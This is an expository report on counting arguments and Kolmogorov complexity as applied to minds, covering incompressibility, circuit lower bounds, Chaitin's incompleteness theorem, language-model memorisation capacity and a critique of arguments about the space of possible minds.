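# Counting arguments and impossibility results for minds with short descriptions

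## What does it mean to bound a mind's description and count the minds below the bound?

Counting arguments about minds start from the premise that a mind is a program, so only finitely many minds can be described in n bits or fewer. What does this imply about what all, some or most minds can do?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the premise to warn against generalising about AI systems, and learning theorists use it to prove guarantees that hold for every short program at once. Both draw on algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded the field independently in the 1960s. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff was motivated by induction, Kolmogorov by information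 and Chaitin by randomness.

### Programs as strings of bits

A program is a finite text, and a computer stores any finite text as a string of bits, each of them a 0 or a 1. The number of bits is the program's description length. There are 2 strings of one bit, 4 of two bits and 2^k of k bits. Adding up every length from 0 to n, with the empty string as the single string of length 0, gives

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1.

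Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, use this sum to show that only finitely many objects can have short descriptions. There are 15 strings of at most 3 bits and 2,047 of at most 10 bits. Each extra bit roughly doubles the total, so slightly more than half of the strings of at most n bits have exactly n bits.

Hardware imposes such a bound on any real machine. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, about 67 million, so the memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with some 20 million digits. Far fewer of these programs play legal chess, and at least one of those must have the best expected result under tournament conditions.

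A theorist may also need the bound for mathematical reasons. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that Orseau and Ring's theory of agents embedded in an environment allows only initial programs up to a length limit l. Without this limit, a designer who knew nothing about the environment might find that the best program is infinitely long.

The bound in these cases applies to the program a mind starts with. A mind with a short description can still fill a large memory with what it later observes.

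### Programs and behaviours

The number of strings is only an upper bound on the number of different minds, because two programs can behave identically. Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent program from the agent function it implements. The agent function maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action, but does not specify how the agent arrives at that action. It corresponds to what this report calls the mind's behaviour, the complete mapping from inputs to outputs.

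Take a toy mind that sees three bits and answers with one. It has 8 possible inputs, from 000 to 111. A behaviour fixes one answer for each of them, so eight bits are enough to write it down, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible behaviours. Here is the one that answers 1 exactly when the input has an odd number of 1s:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
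| Answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The string 01101001 is the whole behaviour. One program for it stores those eight answers in a look-up table and returns the one that matches the input. Another adds up the three input bits and returns the remainder after division by 2. A third starts with the answer 0 and flips it whenever it reads a 1. Adding instructions that have no effect produces more programs for the same behaviour.

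An input of k bits can take 2^k values, which allows 2^(2^k) behaviours. A look-up table for 20-bit inputs takes 1,048,576 bits, while the program that adds and divides hardly grows as k increases.

At most 2^(n+1) − 1 behaviours have a program of n bits or fewer. The true number is generally lower because, as Bédard points out, some short programs never halt and some produce the same output as others. Description length also doesn't measure running time. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on a machine only if some program delivers each action at the right moment. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game may be short, but it would run out of time long before it chose a move.

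### Kolmogorov complexity

Since a behaviour can have many programs, its natural measure is the length of the shortest one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

U is the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language that runs the programs. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s. A loop can print it using about 14 bits to state the number 10,000, plus a few fixed instructions. An incompressible string, by contrast, has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it.

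The definition applies to strings, but minds are mappings, so *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a theory of agents that are part of the computation they live in, treats an agent's input-output behaviour as a finite string. In the toy case, the string is the row of answers. The shortest program that prints this row is about as long as the shortest program that acts as the mind. A program that prints the row can act as the mind if we add a few instructions to find and return the entry for the current input. A program that answers single inputs can print the row by running through all the inputs in order, if it is given the number of input bits. The two shortest lengths therefore differ by at most a fixed amount plus the few bits that state the input size.

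No program can compute K for every string. Finding an n-bit program for a behaviour shows that its complexity is at most n. Showing that no shorter program exists is much harder, and there is no general method for it.

### The reference machine and the constant

K(x) depends on the choice of U, since one language may have a single command for what another needs a page to express. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal languages there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

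|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

Grünwald and Vitányi prove it by running programs from one language in another. Suppose the shortest Java program for x has 5,000 bits. A LISP program can consist of a Java interpreter followed by those same 5,000 bits, so the complexity of x in LISP is at most 5,000 plus the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. Swapping the languages gives the inequality in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most c, the length of the longer interpreter.

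The constant c hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can matter more than anything else. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on a language of thought for short sequences, calls the dependence on the machine "a fundamental problem". The eight-bit behaviours of the toy mind are an extreme case. Even a hundred-bit interpreter is longer than any of them, so the theorem does not determine which of the 256 is simplest. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) says that c can be arbitrarily large in practice.

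The constant c can be large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine that copies an ordinary one, except that when given one very short program, it runs the ordinary machine on a long program chosen in advance. A mind that needs a billion bits on the ordinary machine could then need only a few on the modified one, because the long program is built into the machine. An optimal machine is one that no other machine beats by more than a constant, and Gács (2021) notes in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that for every string, some optimal machine gives it a complexity of 0. The theorem still holds because the constant between the two machines is large enough to cover the difference.

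One might rule out such machines by capping the size of the Turing machines that implement the reference language, which Gács observes also caps the constants. In a 1965 passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically well defined. But this was an expectation rather than a theorem, and he doubted that anyone could single out one machine without some arbitrariness. Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly call the theory "inherently asymptotic" because it supports statements about how complexity grows with length, while saying only that some string has complexity b means little.

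Claims about proportions of minds depend more on the choice of machine than claims about the length of one mind's description. If changing the machine shifts each description length by at most 300 bits, the shift is negligible for a description of a billion bits. But 300 extra bits multiply the number of available strings by 2^300, or about 10^90, so changing the machine can change which behaviours make up most of those below a given bound.

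### Prefix-free codes and the Kraft inequality

Some bounds on short programs require programs that mark their own end. A set of strings is prefix-free if no string in it is the beginning of another. Bédard gives a prefix-free code for four letters: A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111. A reader can split 0111010110 into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110 and recover ADABC without waiting for later bits. With the code A = 10, B = 110, C = 1, D = 0, the message 110 could mean B, CA or CCD.

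The Kraft inequality limits how many short codewords such a set can have. If the codewords have lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on, then

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1.

For Bédard's four letters the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, the largest value the inequality allows. The sum cannot exceed 1 because its terms are the probabilities of mutually exclusive events. A run of fair coin flips starts with a particular codeword of l bits with probability 2^(−l). In a prefix-free code, no run can start with two different codewords, since one would then be the beginning of the other. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths.

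If each program in a prefix-free set has weight 2^(−length), the weights add up to at most 1. A fixed total, such as a total probability of error, can therefore be divided among infinitely many prefix-free programs by giving each one a fraction 2^(−length) of it. This bound fails for the set of all strings, because the 2^k strings of length k have a combined weight of 1. The strings of lengths 0 to n then add up to n + 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite.

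Making a program self-delimiting adds little to its length. Grünwald and Vitányi do this for an n-bit string by putting an encoding of its length in front, which brings the total to about n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits, or some 40 extra bits for a million-bit program. Bédard remarks that real programming languages are self-delimiting anyway, because they have instructions that begin and end a program. The symbol K usually stands for the complexity that allows only self-delimiting programs, and C for the plain version that allows any string. Requiring self-delimiting programs also slightly lowers the limit on how many there can be. Each program of at most n bits has a share of at least 2^(−n), and the shares sum to at most 1, so there can be at most 2^n such programs.

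### All, some and most

A single counterexample refutes the claim that all minds of at most n bits have property P. Proving the claim requires an argument from something all these minds have in common, because nobody can inspect them one at a time. One example is enough to prove that some mind of at most n bits has property P, but refuting this requires showing that every such mind lacks P.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work, puts numbers on this contrast. If a mind's design involves at least a billion binary choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs. A claim that every design has P then has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one design has P has that many chances to be true. The essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* makes the same point for minds of a trillion bits or less and writes the universal claim as "All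 minds m: X(m)". However many designs there are, refuting the universal claim still requires finding a mind without P or proving that one exists.

For the toy mind with its 256 tables, one can run every short program and see what it does. This approach fails in general because of Rice's theorem, which Bédard proves from the halting problem: no program can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every behaviour has the property or none does. For any particular n, a finite list of correct answers exists, but no single method produces the list for every n.

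Arbital leaves room for properties that most designs have, and a single example can't prove or refute a claim about most designs. Such a claim is about a proportion, which can depend on what is counted. Suppose a toy machine runs programs of exactly 9 bits. If the first bit is 1, the machine uses the other eight as a look-up table for three-bit inputs. If the first bit is 0, it ignores the rest and answers 0 to every input. Of the 512 programs, 257 always answer 0: the 256 that start with 0, and the one whose table is all zeros. Most programs therefore always answer 0, but 255 of the 256 possible behaviours include answering 1 to at least one input. So a claim about most minds has no truth value until someone specifies whether to count programs or behaviours, on which machine, and with what weights.

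Most proofs and refutations of such claims rely on three tools. Counting compares the sizes of two sets. If there are more behaviours than short programs, some behaviour has no short program. A diagonal argument refutes the claim that some program succeeds in every case by building, for any given program, a case that does the opposite of what the program outputs. Weighting by length, as in the universal prior, halves a program's weight with each extra bit, so that "most" can have a meaning even without a bound on length.

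## What does counting alone show that short programs cannot do?

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and the proof needs nothing except counting. Fix a length n and an allowance c. There are 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each of them prints at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, these programs print less than a fraction

2^(n−c) / 2^n = 2^(−c)

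of them. At least a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of all n-bit strings therefore have complexity n − c or more. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff call such strings c-incompressible.

More than 99% of strings of a given length have no program that saves more than 7 bits, as Shen notes in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015). Fewer than one in a million have a program that saves more than 20 bits. The same bounds hold for strings of a thousand bits or a trillion, and on every reference machine, because the proof depends only on the number of programs, not on what they do. A different machine can give a particular string a short program, but that program then can't describe any other string. Software that claims to compress every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size, an example from Shen, can't work because there are too few short files for all the long ones to have different compressed versions.

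### A mind with a thousand situations

The same count applies to minds if we write a mind's behaviour as a string of answers. Suppose a mind answers yes or no in each of 1,000 situations. Its behaviour is then a string of 1,000 bits, and there are 2^1000 such strings, or about 10^301.

There are 2^101 − 1 programs of at most 100 bits. Even if no two of them behave alike, they realise fewer than 2^101 behaviours, which is less than one in 10^270. Allowing longer programs helps very slowly. Programs of at most 999 bits number 2^1000 − 1, which is still one too few to realise every behaviour. A look-up table realises any behaviour in 1,000 bits plus the instructions for finding an entry, so for most behaviours the table is close to the best possible program. (A limit well below 1,000 bits excludes the full table, which is why some arguments use a size limit to rule out look-up tables.)

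Giving every program the same encyclopedia to consult doesn't help either. Each program still has only one behaviour, so there are still no more behaviours than programs. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) states the bound in this form, with an arbitrary auxiliary text available to all programs. Extra text can help if it varies with the right answers. A short program that learns from observation can behave differently in different worlds, because its observations provide the missing bits. So the limit applies to what a mind can do with its program alone, or after a fixed course of observation.

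### Allowing for errors

A useful mind may not need to get all 1,000 answers right. Suppose it can be wrong in up to 10% of the situations. A program then covers every behaviour that differs from its own in at most 100 places, so we need to count those behaviours.

Toss a biased coin 1,000 times, with a 10% chance of heads each time, and let heads mark the situations in which the program errs. A particular pattern with exactly 100 heads has probability 0.1^100 × 0.9^900. A pattern with fewer heads is more probable, since tails are likelier than heads. The logarithm of this number involves the binary entropy

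H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and H(0.1) is about 0.469, so every pattern with at most 100 heads has a probability of at least 2^(−469). The probabilities of different patterns cannot add up to more than 1. There are therefore at most 2^469 such patterns, and each program covers at most 2^469 behaviours. In general, a program that may err in a fraction p of m situations, with p no more than one half, covers at most 2^(H(p)m).

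To cover all 2^1000 behaviours, we need at least 2^1000 / 2^469 = 2^531 programs. Some of them must have about 530 bits. Tolerating 10% errors thus saves almost half of the description, a good deal more than 10%. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| Errors allowed | H(p) | Bits needed to cover every behaviour, at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 920 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 530 |
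| 25% | 0.811 | 190 |
| 40% | 0.971 | 30 |

The requirement disappears at 50% accuracy. Two programs are enough, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no, because for any behaviour one of them is right at least half the time.

The bound is nearly tight. If we draw about 2^545 tables at random, the expected number of behaviours that none of them covers is less than one, so some collection of that size covers every behaviour. A fixed program can search for the first such collection, and 545 more bits specify which table to use.

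For more than 98% of the behaviours, every program of at most 100 bits errs in more than 310 of the 1,000 situations. This holds even if someone who knows all the right answers picks the best program. Tossing a coin in each situation would give about 500 errors, so the best short program for a typical behaviour does better than chance, but not by much.

### Shannon's circuit count

Claude Shannon used a count of this kind in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), before Kolmogorov complexity was defined. The paper is about designing switching networks, and the modern version of its result concerns logic circuits. A Boolean function maps n bits to a single bit, like the toy mind with three-bit inputs. A circuit computes such a function with AND, OR and NOT gates, each of which acts on input bits or the outputs of earlier gates.

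The University of Washington lecture notes *tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments* count the possible circuits with s gates. Each gate is specified by its type and the sources of its inputs, which gives at most 3s² + n options. There are therefore at most (3s² + n)^s circuits, which is less than 2^(3s log₂ s) for n above 4 and the circuit sizes considered here. When s = 2^n / (3n), there are fewer circuits than the 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n input bits, so some function needs a larger circuit. When s = 2^n / (4n), the circuits compute at most one in every 2^(2^(n−2)) functions. For 20 input bits, circuits of 13,000 gates compute at most one in every 2^262,144 functions.

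Nearly all functions thus need circuits that grow almost as fast as the look-up table, and no function needs much more than that. Beame and Sabharwal (2004) cite Shannon's result alongside Lupanov's 1965 theorem that a circuit of about 2^n / n gates is enough for any Boolean function.

*Information Theory and the Complexity of Switching Networks* (1975) examines how much smaller circuits can be if they may give some wrong answers. Counting limits the reduction, because each circuit covers at most 2^(0.469 × 2^n) functions when 10% of the answers may be wrong. The smallest size at which the circuits could cover all functions then drops from 2^n / (3n) to a little over half of that, so small circuits still cannot compute most functions, even with 10% of the answers wrong.

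Circuit size is a different measure from description length. A program can run the same few instructions billions of times, while a circuit uses each gate once per input, so circuit size limits the amount of computation as well as the length of the description. Some functions have short descriptions but need large circuits. One example is the first Boolean function of n bits, in alphabetical order of truth tables, that no circuit of 2^n / (3n) gates computes. A short program can find it by listing the truth tables of all circuits of that size and taking the first table missing from the list.

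### No example of a hard case

The search through all circuits would find a hard function, but even for 20 input bits there are more circuits than any computer could ever examine. The search would also produce a function that nobody has any other reason to compute. Complexity theorists would like to show that familiar problems need large circuits, especially problems in NP, the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly, but counting does not help them do so. *Circuit Lower Bounds*, a set of lecture slides by Umans that is now some years old, gives 4.5n gates as the best lower bound then known for a problem in NP, where n is the number of input bits. Almost all functions need a number of gates exponential in n.

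Suppose we want to confirm that no program of 100 bits or fewer prints a certain string. We can run all of them, but however long we wait, some will still be running, and we have no general method for telling which of these will never stop. For this reason, as Hu remarks in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), we cannot in general certify that a program is the shortest for its string.

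Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits what proof can achieve where running the programs fails. It concerns formal systems, such as formal arithmetic or set theory, whose theorems a program can list. For any consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x.

*The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Kritchman and Raz, 2010) gives the proof in a few lines. If the system proves such a statement for some large L, a program can go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes "K(x) > L" for some x, and print that x. The program consists of fixed instructions plus the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and L is 20,000, the program has about 10,015 bits, but it prints a string that the system has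 proved to have no program of 20,000 bits or fewer. The statement is therefore false, and the system can also prove that it is false by following the program's run step by step. A consistent system cannot prove both a statement and its negation, so it cannot prove the original statement.

The argument is a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". That phrase has ten words, so it appears to define the integer after all. Chaitin's version uses the first string that turns up in the list of proofs rather than the smallest, as *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) points out. A program can therefore search for this string.

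The search could take longer than the age of the universe, but running time adds nothing to the program's length. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, says the key to the proof is that the program can be short because it doesn't have to contain a guarantee that it will halt. Coquand had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write out the whole argument for the proof checker Agda, and wrote none of the code himself. The checked version is constructive and includes a procedure that turns any proof of "K(x) > L" into a proof that 0 = 1.

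Shen gives 100,000 bits as a rough upper estimate of L for most natural choices of system and machine. If we toss a fair coin a million times and write down the results, then by the count at the start, the chance that this string has complexity 100,000 or less is below one in 2^899,999. We can therefore be practically certain that its complexity is higher, yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it.

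### Finding hard cases by elimination

Counting proves that complex integers exist, but a consistent system cannot use it to identify one by eliminating the simple ones. There are more integers from 0 to 2^(L+1) than programs of at most L bits, so at least one of these integers has complexity above L, and the system can prove this. Kritchman and Raz then suppose that exactly one does. If we run all the short programs, they will eventually print every other integer in the range. The completed runs, together with the count, would then prove that the remaining integer is complex. By Chaitin's theorem this cannot happen in a consistent system, so there must be at least two complex integers. If there were exactly two, the same reasoning would apply again, and so on for three or more.

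A system that could prove its own consistency could carry out all these steps itself, and would eventually prove that the number of complex integers in the range exceeds the total number of integers in it. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In a search for hard cases, ruling out candidates never leaves just one.

### What the bound depends on

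Adding axioms can raise L, but it also makes the system take longer to describe. Someone could adopt "K(x) > 500,000" as an axiom for the string x of coin tosses, and would probably be right. The new system then contains the whole of x, so it takes at least as many bits to describe as x does, less a constant. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff give Chaitin's general result that L exceeds the complexity of the axioms by at most a constant.

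Chaitin took this to mean that the complexity of a system measures its power. Raatikainen objected in 1998 that the constant depends on the reference machine. For any system, one can choose a machine that makes the bound 0 or as large as one likes. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff accept the mathematics but reply that such machines are unnatural, and that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be equally arbitrary if one allowed them. They also cite a 2005 result by Calude and Jürgensen for a related class of formulas. As the formulas get longer, the probability that a formula is provable tends to zero, while the probability that it is true stays above a fixed positive number. Raatikainen's objection is a good reason not to read much into the exact value of L, but it doesn't affect the theorem, since some such bound exists on every machine.

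For minds, the theorem matters once descriptions are long. It still allows proofs about particular behaviours of a few hundred bits. But a proof that no program of at most a million bits can do a certain finite task would imply that the complete table of right answers, written as a string, has complexity of nearly a million bits or more. On Shen's estimate, formal arithmetic and set theory contain no such proof. Shane Legg has shown that a similar limit applies to proofs about programs that predict sequences.

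### Is the behaviour that the world requires a hard one?

Counting also leaves open whether short programs can produce the behaviours that anyone would want from a mind, which is probably the more serious question in practice. Nearly all of the 2^1000 ways to assign yes or no to the thousand situations have no pattern, and the behaviours we would want may all be among the exceptions.

Even an unremarkable pattern can shorten a description. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff show that long palindromes have complexity of about half their length, since the second half repeats the first in reverse. They also show that a program can identify a long string in which at most a third of the digits are 0 by its position in a list of all such strings. There are few enough of these that the position takes only about 0.92 bits per digit. The same method applies to a mind for which "yes" is the right answer in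 at most 100 of the 1,000 situations. Its possible behaviours correspond to the error patterns we have already counted, so about 469 bits and some fixed instructions are enough to describe it.

More generally, if we know that the world requires one of N behaviours and have a short program that lists them, log₂ N bits are enough to pick out the right one. Counting shows that at least one of the N needs nearly that many bits. This bound therefore depends on N, which is 2^1000 when we know nothing about the world.

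Can N be large in a world with a simple structure? Emadi gives an example from the theory of causation. Imagine a master switch that is on or off with equal probability, m switches that copy it, and m lamps. Each lamp is wired to some of the copying switches and lights when the master switch and all the switches wired to it are on. Anyone who only watches sees everything on half the time and everything off the other half, whatever the wiring. The wiring matters when someone forces one of the copying switches off. The lamps wired to that switch then stay off, while the others still light half the time.

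Each of the m² possible wires between m switches and m lamps may be present or absent, so there are 2^(m²) wirings, each giving different answers about what happens when someone intervenes. With 100 switches and 100 lamps, most wirings take close to 10,000 bits to describe, although a few lines can describe everything a passive observer could see. The number of bits needed still grows in proportion to m² if the stated probabilities may be somewhat inaccurate.

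The example shows that counting can establish results about structured tasks, but the result for "most wirings" assumes that someone chose the wiring at random, with every wire as likely to be present as absent. If an engineer connected each lamp to the switch opposite it, a single sentence would describe the wiring. Whether real environments resemble the random panel or the engineer's is an empirical question.

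### How much a language model can store

Researchers have measured the limit for language models. A language model is a program with a fairly short fixed part and a very long list of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a model with P parameters has 2^(16P) possible settings, so it can store at most 16P bits about its training data. A trained model might store far less.

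In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information models can memorise. They trained models on random text, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could improve only by memorising it. Each token, the unit of text that a model reads, was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits. Each sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits, so the total information in a dataset was 704 bits times the number of sequences.

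After training, the researchers calculated how many bits were needed to encode the dataset with the model's help. The code is short when the model assigns high probability to the right next token. They counted the reduction from the original number of bits as the amount the model had memorised. For each model, they repeated this with datasets of increasing size and took the largest reduction as its capacity. The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 1 to 8 layers and 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and trained for a million steps.

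The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount memorised levelled off at a point roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Models with 16-bit parameters memorised an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94 for individual models. The headline figure is about 3.6. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 random sequences.

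Doubling the precision to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only to 3.83 bits. So the models used less than a quarter of the available bits at 16-bit precision, and about an eighth at 32-bit. Morris and colleagues add that their figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent, which improves the parameters in small steps, may not find the best setting.

The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it has to store and how one measures capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after a thousand exposures to each fact. Storing each parameter in 8 bits left this figure unchanged, but storing it in 4 bits cut the figure to 0.7. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and got only 0.78 bits per parameter for its own models. All three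 studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relation in reverse. It takes models whose parameters outsiders cannot inspect and estimates their size from the facts they know.

Real text differs from random tokens in the way the second weakness of the counting argument would lead us to expect. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter still applies to a model 400 times larger than any they measured in this way, this model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of its training text. Whatever it gets right across the rest of the text must come from regularities.

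Their experiments on web text fit this picture. Models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still larger datasets, they memorised less about each passage and predicted new text better. The researchers also tested how often a model could continue a passage word for word from its first tokens. Models trained on the largest datasets, with duplicates removed, did this almost exactly as often for passages they had never seen as for passages from their training.

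## Does the sheer number of possible minds refute claims about all of them?

There are far more behaviours than short programs, so most behaviours can't be produced by any short program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues from the number of programs alone. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he considers all minds with a description of a trillion bits or less. A claim about all of them has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", a number with about 300 billion digits, and a claim about at least one of them has as many chances to be true. He concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

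Yudkowsky was responding to people who asked him what AIs would be like, which he calls a trick question because humans share one brain architecture while "artificial intelligence" covers nearly every other kind of mind. People who think they know what any mind would do have usually imagined themselves in its place. Arbital more cautiously calls universal claims only "much more dubious" than existential ones. It adds that if most designs share a property we dislike, we may still find an unusual design that lacks it.

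The number of possible minds is a sensible reason to avoid careless generalising. To argue from it that a particular claim about all minds is false, one also needs a way to get from the number of chances for the claim to fail to the probability that it does.

### What "chances" would have to mean

Suppose that each of N minds is an exception to some claim with probability q, independently of the others. A single mind conforms with probability 1 − q, so all N conform with probability

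(1 − q)^N ≈ exp(−Nq)

when q is small. The product Nq is the expected number of exceptions, and it alone determines the result:

| Expected exceptions, Nq | Probability that the claim is true of all N minds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 100 | about 4 in 10^44 |

Yudkowsky's argument is very strong on these assumptions. With N = 2^(10^12), the claim about all minds is almost certainly false even if q starts with 300 billion zeros after the decimal point. It has a fair chance of being true only if q is around 1/N or smaller.

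But if q is the actual share of minds that lack the property, the argument is circular. Once we fix a property and a reference machine, that share is a definite number, either 0 or at least 1/N. Assuming it is at least 1/N means assuming that an exception exists, which the argument was supposed to show. So q has to measure our uncertainty about each mind, and the formula then requires that learning about one mind would tell us nothing about the others.

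That is rarely our situation. Suppose we give probability r to the hypothesis that something about minds in general forces them all to have property P. If nothing does, each mind is an exception with probability q, independently of the rest. The claim is then true with probability

r + (1 − r) exp(−Nq).

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only r. Because r is the same for a thousand minds as for 2^(10^12), someone who began with a good reason to believe the claim can keep believing it.

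Examining minds does affect r. If r starts at 1% and q is one half, finding P in twenty randomly drawn minds raises r to about 99.99%. If q is one in a thousand, it takes about 4,600 minds to raise r to 50%. But nobody has such a random sample. All humans are a tiny dot on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, and seeing a property in every human is weak evidence about other minds.

N can also overstate the number of separate cases. Suppose a design involves the billion binary choices that Arbital imagines, but only 20 of them affect whether it has P. Then there are only about a million separate cases, because designs that differ only in the other choices either all have P or all lack it. A reader commenting on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* accepts the argument when the property corresponds to one bit of the mind's specification, but doubts it for higher-level properties. In the single-bit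 case, exceptions certainly exist, since for every string with a 1 in that position there is another with a 0. Those two strings are enough to refute the claim without the other 2^(10^12).

The counting argument is right about properties chosen at random. If we treat a property as the set of minds that have it, N minds have 2^N such sets, and only one contains every mind, so a random property almost certainly has exceptions. But people don't choose the properties they make claims about at random. A sentence of 100 characters takes 800 bits to store, so such sentences can express at most 2^800 properties, a vanishing share of the 2^N. These properties are as untypical of all properties as useful behaviours are of all behaviours. A comment on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* gives the example "every number is positive", said of the numbers from one to a trillion. The claim could fail for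 any of a trillion numbers, but it is true of them all.

### Claims that no number of minds can refute

The reader of *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* who doubted the argument for higher-level properties also offers a universal claim about minds that is certainly true. No mind of a trillion bits can tell, for every program, whether that program will halt. Suppose a mind H could. Then we could write a program D that reads the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever, and if H answers no, D stops. When we give D its own text, D halts if and only if H answers that D doesn't halt, so H is wrong about D.

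This diagonal argument works for any H, whatever its length, so a single proof rules out all 2^(10^12) possible counterexamples to the claim.

A very similar claim, that no mind of at most a trillion bits can decide halting for all programs of at most a *billion* bits, is false. Let h be the number of those programs that halt, which is less than 2^(1,000,000,001) and so can be written in a billion and one bits. A mind with h built in can run all the programs side by side until h of them have stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. It needs little more than a billion bits, although nobody knows h and the run would outlast the universe. The diagonal argument doesn't apply here, because a program D that contained this mind would be longer than a billion bits, and the mind doesn't have to decide programs of that length. Both claims are about the same set of minds, so the size of the set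 can't explain why only one of them is true.

Yudkowsky allowed for such cases. He wrote that somewhere there is a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property", and a reader cited this in his defence. A mind that decides halting for all programs is not logically consistent, so it isn't a counterexample to that sentence. But the qualification means that we can't use the number of possible minds against a universal claim until we know that an exception would be consistent, and in the case of halting it takes a proof to show that an exception is inconsistent.

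An exception to a universal claim can be consistent and still need more bits than the limit allows. One example is the claim that no mind of at most a trillion bits can reproduce, from its program alone, an already recorded list of two trillion fair coin tosses. A mind that stores the whole list is consistent, but it needs about two trillion bits. Each program within the limit has a chance of at most 2^(−2 × 10^12) of reproducing the list, and as with the earlier string of a million tosses, there are far too few such programs for any to be likely to succeed. Here q is far below 1/N, so the count supports the universal claim, as it does when learning theorists prove guarantees for every short hypothesis.

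In other cases the warning is apt. One commenter on the essay proposes, as an extremely rare universal truth, that no intelligent being can predict its own actions. But a program that chooses an action, announces it and then carries it out has correctly predicted its own action, and its way of choosing can be as intelligent as we like. The claim is true of a mind that always does the opposite of what it announces, and perhaps the commenter meant a prediction made before the decision. Still, the program is an easy counterexample to the claim as stated, and we found it by thinking about how such a program would work.

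### Altering a mind so that it disagrees

A day after the first essay, Yudkowsky applied the counting argument to persuasion in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He claimed that for every argument, however convincing it seems to us, there should be at least one possible mind that doesn't accept it. He also describes how to construct such a mind, so his claim doesn't rest only on the number of possible minds, which would give it all the weaknesses above.

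Yudkowsky argues that if a mind is only a program, then whether an argument compels its assent depends on that program. He imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts at time T, indicating that the mind has just assented to an argument. A second mind is nearly identical but has a trapdoor under that transistor. At time T a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, and the second mind dissents. He uses the example to argue against the idea that every mind has an irreducible core of reasonableness, a ghost in the machine that a valid argument would persuade regardless of the program.

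The same construction works for programs. Let M be a mind that assents to argument A, and let M′ be a program that runs M but changes its answer on A from yes to no. Suppose this change adds c bits. If at least one mind has a description of at most n − c bits, then either that mind does not assent to A, or its altered version, which has at most n bits, does not. So the minds of at most n bits do not all assent to A.

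This proof uses one mind and an altered version of it, so it would work even if those were the only two minds. The limit n matters only when it is within c bits of the shortest mind's length. The altered version may then be too long to count, and the universal claim could be true.

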